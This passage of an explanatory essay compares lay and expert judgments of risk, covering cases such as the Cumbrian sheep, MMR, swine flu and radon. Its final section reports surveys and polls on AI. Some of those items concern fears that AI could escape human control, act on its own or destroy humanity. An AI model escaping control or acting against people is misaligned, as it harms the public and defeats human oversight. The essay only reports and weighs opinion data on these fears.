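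| Flint | Brown water | Money saved by the switch | Corroded pipes, lead | How much harm the lead did |
| BSE | Very little | To protect beef sales | People could catch it | Fears of mass deaths |
| MMR | Symptoms after an injection | To keep vaccination rates high | Nothing | That the vaccine caused autism |

Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism were misled by the limits of what they could observe. If 600,000 children a year receive the vaccine and 1 in 100 of them develops signs of autism, spread evenly over the following 18 months, more than 300 families a year will notice the signs within a month of the injection by chance alone. Each family sees its own child change soon after the injection, but cannot see all the children who had the injection and did not change, or who changed without it.

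A sheep farmer is in a much better position because he sees every year what happens when too many animals graze a field. This is the kind of regular feedback that makes weather forecasters accurate. In Flint, hundreds of people saw the water change soon after the city switched its source. Woburn lies between these cases and the MMR case. The parents there could count sick children and notice foul water, but linking the two required comparisons that no family could make. Lay observation seems to be good evidence that something has changed or that a plan won't work, but poor evidence about what causes a rare disease.

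The motive to reassure is a weaker guide. Officials tend to reassure people about safe things too, and an employer's interest can bias an expert's judgment without making it false. If officials call a technology safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, they are only about 1.2 times as likely to offer reassurance in the first case as in the second. A sensible listener should then give their reassurance little weight, but shouldn't take it as a sign of danger.

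These cases have little in common with ranking nuclear power as riskier than handguns. The farmers, the Woburn parents and the people of Flint made claims about one place, most of which could be checked. People who doubted the safety of beef came closest to expressing a general feeling that a technology was unsafe. They were right that there was a danger, but their doubts gave no useful indication of its size.

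### Experts without certificates, or people with reasons for distrust

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, deny that the Cumbrian case shows lay people outperforming experts, because they think the farmers were experts. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and prefer "experience-based experts", meaning people who have specialist skill but no certificate for it. Such people are found only in small groups within the population.

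Collins and Evans distinguish people who know a field well enough to contribute to it from people who know it well enough to hold an interesting conversation with contributors. The farmers could contribute to the science of sheep on contaminated hills. The ministry's scientists needed only to learn enough about farming to understand and use what the farmers knew, but seemed reluctant to. If they would not, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist could have put the farmers' case in terms the ministry's scientists recognised.

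By the same argument, a scientist outside her own field has no more standing than any other citizen. Members of the public also don't become experts on reactors because some farmers are experts on sheep.

This reading fits the fences and the valley grass very well, but it fits less well when Collins and Evans credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. The farmers had that experience, but nobody had measured the caesium on the hilltops, so their experience could not have taught them how caesium behaves there. On that question they were lay people, as were the people who doubted that beef was safe.

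Wynne attributes the conflict to trust and social identity. The farmers could not check a ratio of caesium isotopes, so they judged the people who reported it. Asked why they doubted the scientists, many cited the secrecy after the 1957 fire. They also remembered that the same scientists had been just as confident about the three weeks and had never admitted the mistake. Some watched an official find 13 or 14 of their sheep above the limit, retest those and get the number down to three. They concluded that the measurements were less exact than the public statements suggested.

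The farmers also felt that officials were ignoring their skill. Some said the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, and others said they were too arrogant to see their own ignorance. These accusations contradict each other, but Wynne thinks this matters little because both expressed the same threat to the farmers' identity as specialists. Many kept their suspicions of Sellafield private because relatives and neighbours worked there.

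Nisbet's account of the later years supports the emphasis on trust. Scientists from a local research institute stayed on the farms for days at a time and talked openly about what they did not know. Their openness helped them gain the trust of the farmers, who continued to distrust the ministry.

Distrust can explain why people disbelieve a statement, but not whether the statement is false. Parents who distrusted the health service over MMR had the same general kind of reasons as the farmers. Collins and colleagues accuse Wynne of tending to argue like a lawyer for the people he studies. In *Accounting for expertise*, the philosopher Darrin Durant (2008) objects that Wynne portrays lay people as able to reflect on their own position and experts as unable to.

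Wynne (2008) replies in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* that the public knows some relevant things better than scientists do, though he never said that it knows better overall, and that many disputes are about which question to ask. In 1986, officials asked whether the lamb was safe to eat, while the farmers asked whether their farms would survive. On this view, each side could have been right about its own question.

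### Why these cases are famous

*Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that cases in which local knowledge proved more sensitive than the experts' accounts have become favourite sites for study. A town whose parents wrongly suspect the water is unlikely to attract years of research. Because of this selection, the cases show that lay people are sometimes right when experts are wrong, but not how often. Estimating that would also require counting similar warnings that proved false.

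The same selection happens within individual cases. People who know the story of the fenced sheep may never have heard that some Cumbrian farmers were sure none of the caesium had come from Chernobyl.

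## Counting true warnings and false alarms

To measure how much public alarm reveals about danger, a researcher would need a list of technologies and a record of which ones alarmed people, and would then have to wait a few decades to see which did serious harm. Each technology would end up in one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 100 technologies, ten of them seriously hazardous:

| | Serious hazard | No serious hazard |
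| --- | --- | --- |
| Public alarm | 8 | 18 |
| No public alarm | 2 | 72 |

The hit rate is the share of serious hazards that alarmed people, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of the other technologies that alarmed people, 18 out of 90, or 20%. Dividing 80% by 20% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, so alarm is four times as likely when a technology is seriously hazardous as when it isn't. Doctors assess diagnostic tests with the same ratio, which *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines from the same four cells. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that a test with a ratio of 1 is useless. A public that feared everything would have a ratio of 1, because its hit rate and false alarm rate would both be 100%.

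Before anyone reacts, the odds that a technology on this list is a serious hazard are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after an alarm, which are 4 to 9. That is a probability of 31%, which matches the 8 true alarms out of 26. So when serious hazards are rare, an alarm can be evidence of danger even if most alarms are false.

With tornado warnings, it is easy to confuse the false alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report that American forecasters warn of about 7 in 10 tornadoes and that about three quarters of their warnings are false. With some 1,200 tornadoes a year, that means roughly 840 correct warnings and 2,520 false ones. The false alarm rate is 2,520 divided by the number of occasions without a tornado, so it depends on what counts as an occasion. If each day in each of about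 3,100 counties counts, there are over a million occasions a year, the false alarm rate is 0.2% and the likelihood ratio is about 300. If only storms that might have produced a tornado count, and we suppose there are 20,000 of those a year, the rate is 13% and the ratio is below 6.

Forecasters can at least agree on a unit and count. For technologies, researchers have mostly collected the alarms.

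### Thirty-one warnings, decades later

Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) contains more than 40 case studies of public alarm over technology, which he meant as a representative sample of the concerns then in the news. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur went back to these cases to see which warnings had been right. He dropped those that involved no serious threat to human health, such as a maize blight and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. That left 31 warnings, made between about 1948 and 1971, on subjects from thalidomide to injuries on artificial turf.

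Mazur generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, even where some experts disagreed, because one can find an expert to defend nearly any warning. Where the science was unsettled, he followed regulators' decisions. He therefore counted the early warnings about unnecessary X-rays as valid, although nobody knows whether very low doses do any harm. This rule is reasonable for a regulator, but it means that some warnings count as true because of policy rather than evidence.

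He counted 18 valid warnings and 13 invalid ones, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute that published the book. 58% of the 31 warnings were therefore valid. Even if they were a random sample of such warnings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%.

The source of a warning was the best clue to its truth. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. The alarm over shoe-shop fluoroscopes, X-ray machines for fitting shoes, rested on accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The alarm over fluoride in drinking water began with politically active lay people in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison". (Most experts still regard fluoridation as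 safe. But the US National Toxicology Program concluded in 2024, with moderate confidence, that levels about twice those in treated American water are linked to lower IQ in children, so verdicts of this kind can shift.)

Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. Journalists and campaigners pushed true and false warnings equally hard.

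Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about the pesticide DDT, had two of Mazur's marks of a false alarm. Carson wrote as a citizen rather than a working research scientist, and her book came out soon after the scares over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries. DDT did turn out to devastate birds of prey. Mazur's clues help estimate how likely a warning is to be true, but a reader who had used them to rule warnings out would have dismissed one of the most important environmental warnings of the century.

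### Four false positives in 88 cases

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible serious harm before the proof is complete, say it leads to regulation of risks that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 claimed examples, which they assessed in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They accepted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist.

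Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, list all 88 with a verdict on each. The verdicts add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
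| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were the American warning label on saccharin, a drive to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a blight returned, the US Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and the swine flu campaign of 1976.

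The flu campaign was the only one that killed people. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Leading scientists voted unanimously at a meeting to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never came back. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

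The decision may still have been sensible. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of a similar pandemic would have meant several hundred expected deaths. Mazur also distinguishes whether a warning was true from whether it was wise at the time.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the real hazards on which governments failed to act. Their evidence doesn't support this comparison, because the two sets of cases were compiled in different ways. Critics had already called the 88 possible false positives excessive precaution, mostly in four publications, so 4 out of 88 is only the share of those accusations that held up. The false negatives come from an earlier volume from the same agency, which consisted entirely of neglected warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives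 for examples of needless precaution but received none they could use.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed the 2007 paper's verdicts, arguing that it called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. It also counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. In his view, such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the paper found so few false positives.

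Some entries in the list support his objection. One "real risk" is monosodium glutamate, which the Food and Drug Administration classes as generally recognised as safe. Another is homocysteine, a substance in the blood that some scientists blamed for clogged arteries, but large trials found that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. Most of the 28 have stronger evidence behind them, including the hole in the ozone layer, PCBs and global warming, so his objection probably changes the total by only a few.

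The 32 undecided cases matter more. Hansen and colleagues called an alarm false only if they had high confidence that the risk was absent, which is hard to establish. At the time of the chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". Mazur was readier to decide, writing that silicone breast implants do not cause degenerative disease and that power lines probably do not cause a significant rise in leukaemia. The European list leaves both implants and electromagnetic fields open. Of the other 32 cases, which were judged either real or false, 4 were false, or about 13%. If half the undecided alarms are also false, the share among all 64 cases rises to 31%, and if all of them are, to 56%. Mazur's 42% is within that range.

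Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They answer that their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that the number of cases gives them confidence in the main finding. Transparency is a good reply, but the number of cases is a poor one because adding cases does not correct a bias in the rule used to sort them.

### Alarms that began with experts

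Neither collection tests lay intuition. Most of the warnings in them probably started with scientists or officials and reached lay people afterwards, as all four false positives did. In two of these, the public was, if anything, calmer than the professionals. About four fifths of Americans did not take the swine flu vaccine, though delays in the programme also reduced uptake. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, so many consumers protested that Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Shoppers, however, kept avoiding irradiated food after the World Health Organization had judged it safe in 1981.

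Mazur's 58% combines research findings with citizens' suspicions, which were less accurate, so it does not measure the accuracy of the public's instincts. Cases in which lay people were right, such as that of the Cumbrian farmers, cannot show that accuracy either, because researchers chose them for their outcome.

The rule that a government must have acted also excludes the false alarms in which lay people matter most. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism is on the European list as an alarm without regulation, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Parents did act on the fear, and in England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

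This alarm also had a scientific source. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London teaching hospital, and his colleagues published a paper about 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. By Mazur's best clue, the alarm looked like a true warning. But the evidence was weak. A few parents and doctors recalled that symptoms had begun soon after the injection, and there was no comparison group. Ten co-authors withdrew the interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported that, among 657,461 Danish children, the vaccinated were no more likely to develop autism than the unvaccinated (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

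The fear of genetically modified food is more clearly a lay one. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults thought such food generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Most of those members don't work on food or genetics, so by the definition used here they are lay people on this subject too, though they may be better at finding out what the specialists think. Across 20 countries and territories that Pew surveyed in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% called the food unsafe and 13% called it safe.

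The 2016 US National Academies report drew on more than 900 studies and found no added risk from eating genetically engineered crops. Its committee also compared trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten the food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no difference that suggested the crops were causing harm. Comparing whole countries could miss a small effect, but not a large one.

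The fear therefore looks like a false alarm about food safety. Hansen and Tickner class genetically modified organisms as undecided, and some objections to these organisms have nothing to do with eating. The same committee called weeds that have evolved herbicide resistance a major agricultural problem. A survey question about eating doesn't show how many of the people who answered "unsafe" were thinking of weeds or seed companies.

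### Hazards that worried few people

In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the Limerick nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, kept setting off the plant's radiation alarms, although the reactor had not yet produced any power. He was bringing the radioactivity in from his house, which had one of the highest radon levels yet measured in a home.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, around 2,900 of them among people who never smoked. The estimate comes from a model based mainly on underground miners, who were exposed to much higher doses. Later studies of ordinary homes support it. In 2005, Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies and found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air.

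The public is calm about radon but not indifferent to radiation. In 1986 people in Vernon, New Jersey, fought a state plan to bring in soil slightly contaminated with radium, the element that gives off radon, although many houses in their region have high natural levels of the gas.

Fine airborne particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, kill far more people. The World Health Organization attributes 4.2 million early deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, mostly because of these particles. Visible smog did cause alarm, and one of Mazur's 31 cases is the smog that killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948. But ordinary city air drew much less attention, from experts as well as the public, until Douglas Dockery and colleagues published a study of six American cities in 1993. They followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted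 city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The United States set its first limit on fine particles in 1997.

Air pollution is only partly a missed hazard, because many people told pollsters that they worried about it but underestimated how much harm it does. Its damage to the heart and lungs is slow, like the harm from lead in petrol, and death certificates rarely list it.

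Both hazards are also on the list of 88 because one critic had dismissed the danger of radon and another the danger of American air pollution. Hansen and Tickner class both as real, so some of the people who collected false alarms were wrong about two large hazards.

### Driving instead of flying

Misplaced fear can kill by sending people towards something more dangerous, as happened in the hurried evacuation around Fukushima. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided planes, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that about 350 more people than usual died on American roads in the last three months of that year, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. He later put the extra deaths over 12 months at about 1,600. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the total might be as high as 2,300.

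These larger figures seem too high to be explained only by people driving instead of flying. American airlines carried passengers about 34 billion fewer domestic miles in 2002 than in 2000. If all those miles had moved to the road, with one person per car and about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been about 500 more deaths a year. Air travel would probably have grown without the attacks, which raises that estimate, but families share cars and many people stayed at home, which lowers it. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that driving had not risen unusually across the country, and that the extra deaths were concentrated in the north-east, where stress and drink may have made people drive worse. The fear probably caused some hundreds of deaths, but it is uncertain how many of those people would otherwise have flown.

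False alarms are also said to make people stop listening to warnings. Lim and colleagues looked for this effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. People who thought false tornado alarms were more common were more likely to say that they took protective action, and the actual record of false alarms in their county made no difference. But an earlier study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Casualties seem better evidence than what people say they do, so the worry is reasonable.

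### The cells that nobody has counted

Every case in Mazur's collection is an alarm, so he filled only the top row of the table, with 18 true alarms and 13 false ones. The bottom row would need the number of serious hazards that alarmed nobody and the number of harmless technologies that alarmed nobody. Radon and fine particles show that the first number is above zero, but not how large it is. The second number means little until someone decides which technologies to count, for example whether to include zips and ballpoint pens.

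The likelihood ratio depends heavily on both. Here is what Mazur's 18 and 13 imply under four invented bottom rows:

| Technologies in total | Missed hazards | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12 | 60% | 1.3% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 9% | 1.6% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 60% | 19% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 42 | 30% | 33% | 0.9 |

An alarm is very strong evidence of danger in the top line and no evidence at all in the bottom line. Nothing in the collections rules out any of the four lines, but the bottom one requires most of the technologies on the list to be serious hazards, which is hard to believe of any list drawn up without knowing the outcomes. That is some reason to think the ratio is above 1 for alarms like Mazur's, though it gives little indication of how far above.

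If a new warning resembles those in Mazur's collection, 58% is already an estimate of the chance that it is true, because that figure reflects how rare hazards were at the time. The likelihood ratio is needed to adjust the estimate when the new case differs from the old ones, for instance because the alarm comes from lay people instead of a laboratory, or because serious hazards are more or less common in that class of technology.

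A better count would start with a list compiled without regard to public alarm, such as every chemical that entered mass production in a given year, and would record public concern before the outcomes were known. The map of 81 hazards comes close, but psychologists chose many of its hazards from those already in the news, so it would still leave the count in the bottom right-hand cell too low.

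## What surveys show about public and expert judgments of AI

Researchers are recording public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone knows how much harm it will do. The German study *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the closest to the Oregon surveys, compared 1,100 members of the public with 119 academics who work on AI.

Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from the ordinary, such as AI creating many jobs, to the speculative, such as AI regarding humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral.

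| Average rating | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely to happen | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Good overall | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did, saw less risk in it and thought it more useful. Even the experts' overall score was slightly negative, but the list mixes plausible and far-fetched developments, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores themselves.

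Brauner and colleagues also calculated how people's overall evaluations depended on their ratings of risk and benefit. Among the public, ten more points of risk lowered the evaluation by 3.6 points, and ten more points of benefit raised it by 7.0. Among the experts, the figures were 2.0 and 6.2. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

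This might suggest that the public thinks worse of AI because it cares more about risk. The published equations allow a check, because one can put one group's average ratings into the other group's equation:

| | Experts' equation | Public's equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' ratings of risk and benefit | −4 | 0 |
| Public's ratings of risk and benefit | −20 | −20 |

Changing the equation makes almost no difference, while changing the ratings moves the result by 16 to 20 points. The public is more negative because it sees AI as riskier and less useful, and the different weights explain almost none of the gap. In the Oregon surveys, much of the disagreement was about what should count as risk. Here it is mostly about how risky and how useful AI will be. The ratings can't be checked against outcomes, though, because a rating of 35 doesn't correspond to any number of injuries or lost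 jobs.

People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. This fits the idea that a general feeling about a technology shapes both ratings, and that experts rely less on that feeling.

Experts and the public largely agreed on which developments were more likely (r = 0.73). But the experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI will destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. They thought it much more likely that AI will improve people's health, but also that it will favour certain groups of people.

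The comparison has the weakness that Rowe and Wright found in older studies. The researchers recruited experts partly through their own contacts. Of the 119 experts, 78% were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the median expert was about 15 years younger. More than half of the experts described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge.

### Specialists and the public in the United States

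A larger American comparison shows where the two groups agree. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report these results, among others:

| Opinion | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
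| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's general effects but just as worried about inaccurate information and bias. Among the experts, 56% were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as were about 60% of the public.

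The experts were more pessimistic than the public about one occupation, truck driving, where 62% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The experts may know more about self-driving vehicles. But economists are the ones who study employment, and by the definition used here, someone who designs AI systems is a lay person on that subject. The experts' optimism about jobs in general therefore deserves less deference than their views on how AI works.

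Expert opinion also differed by gender, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is much wider than the 10-point gap among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women were optimistic. The percentages imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been optimistic instead of 56%, which is still about three times the public's share.

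The AI experts' views also varied by employer, as the toxicologists' did. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew did not weight the experts' answers to match the whole profession, so all these figures describe only those who replied.

### AI beside other hazards

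In at least one study, people rated AI and nuclear power on the same scales. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) describes the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, nuclear energy and vaccination. People judged how risky each source is and rated it on nine scales like those of the Oregon studies, including dread and whether the risk is known to those exposed. The purpose was to test computer models that predict risk ratings. These models need ratings of far more hazards than the usual few dozen.

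A list like this treats AI as one hazard. The map of 81 hazards separated reactor accidents from uranium mining, and a similar list for AI might separate chatbots from autonomous weapons. People distinguish between uses of AI. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 20 countries how much they would fear AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Participants also rated how much each job requires traits such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how far AI could ever have them. They feared AI more when they thought it lacked the traits the job required.

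This fear is about whether a machine suits a role, and most participants had never seen AI do any of these jobs. It could be well founded for care work, which requires warmth, but it gives little information about accidents or misuse.

Some concern about AI also reflects how worried a person is in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 people from Pew's 2024 survey by their pattern of answers about AI. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43%, and "Extreme Alarm" made up 29%. Groups that were more worried about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their own communities as more serious. Some people probably rate most hazards as serious, or use the top of any scale they are given, since roads are unlikely to be more dangerous wherever people fear AI.

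A survey of AI alone will therefore overstate how much of the alarmed 29%'s answer is specific to AI, though they may still be right about AI.

Academic studies have also rarely examined the most extreme fears. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025, and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Most survey evidence on fear of extinction therefore comes from opinion polls.

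### Public concern in 2026

Pew has asked Americans the same question since 2021: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the trend:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
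| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since, although AI systems have become far more capable. The question may miss some changes in opinion, because someone whose concern and excitement both doubled would give the same answer as before.

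Although the total stayed flat, the figure for adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. This group uses AI heavily. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Inexperience with AI therefore can't be the main reason for concern about it.

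In the same survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. While 40% expected AI to harm society, 31% expected it to harm them personally.

Polls in the autumn of 2026 asked directly about survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% of Americans very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as running software, with little supervision.)

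CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans who worry about AI want to slow its development without stopping it, and that they are optimistic about its contribution to science. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

These polls followed several public warnings from people in the industry, so they partly measure how the public reacts to experts, though the concern is older than those warnings. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

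Concern about AI depends more on politics than it used to. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so those advances alone can't explain why concern rose only among liberals. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence, or they may have come to distrust the companies and the government in charge of AI.

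### How likely people think a catastrophe is

None of these polls collected numerical probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "very concerned", because the loss would be so large. Even "somewhat likely" can mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll therefore can't be compared directly with a researcher's estimate of 5%.

The wording of the question also changes which outcomes count:

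| Source | Outcome in question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) | AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds see a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

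Agreeing that AI "could" destroy humanity takes much less confidence than predicting that it will. Two other articles reported similar results in the same week as The Express Tribune: Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which credits a Politico poll. All three may describe the same poll, so they may not be independent findings.

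Researchers and forecasters have estimated the risks of AI, but the best-known surveys of them are now old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, a category that includes human extinction and other disasters.

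In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total. AI researchers seem to find it as hard as anyone else to give consistent probabilities for an event with no precedent.

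In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

Some people in the industry now give far higher numbers. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than one in ten. This is one person's opinion, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to publicize their estimates than people who don't.

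These estimates cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as constant yearly risks. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. A 3% chance between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.04% a year, and 0.38% over the same period is about 0.005%. The safety researcher's estimate is therefore about 27 times the tournament specialists' and more than 200 times the superforecasters'. The risk may not be constant, and part of the difference may reflect new evidence from developments in AI since 2022. Even so, expert estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked.

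### Whether warnings of extinction displace other worries

Some critics argue that these warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, one of which included British as well as American participants.

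One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. All participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their effect would be.

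Reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and expected both to have about equally large effects if they happened.

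One result suggested that reading about extinction might distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that chance could easily explain.

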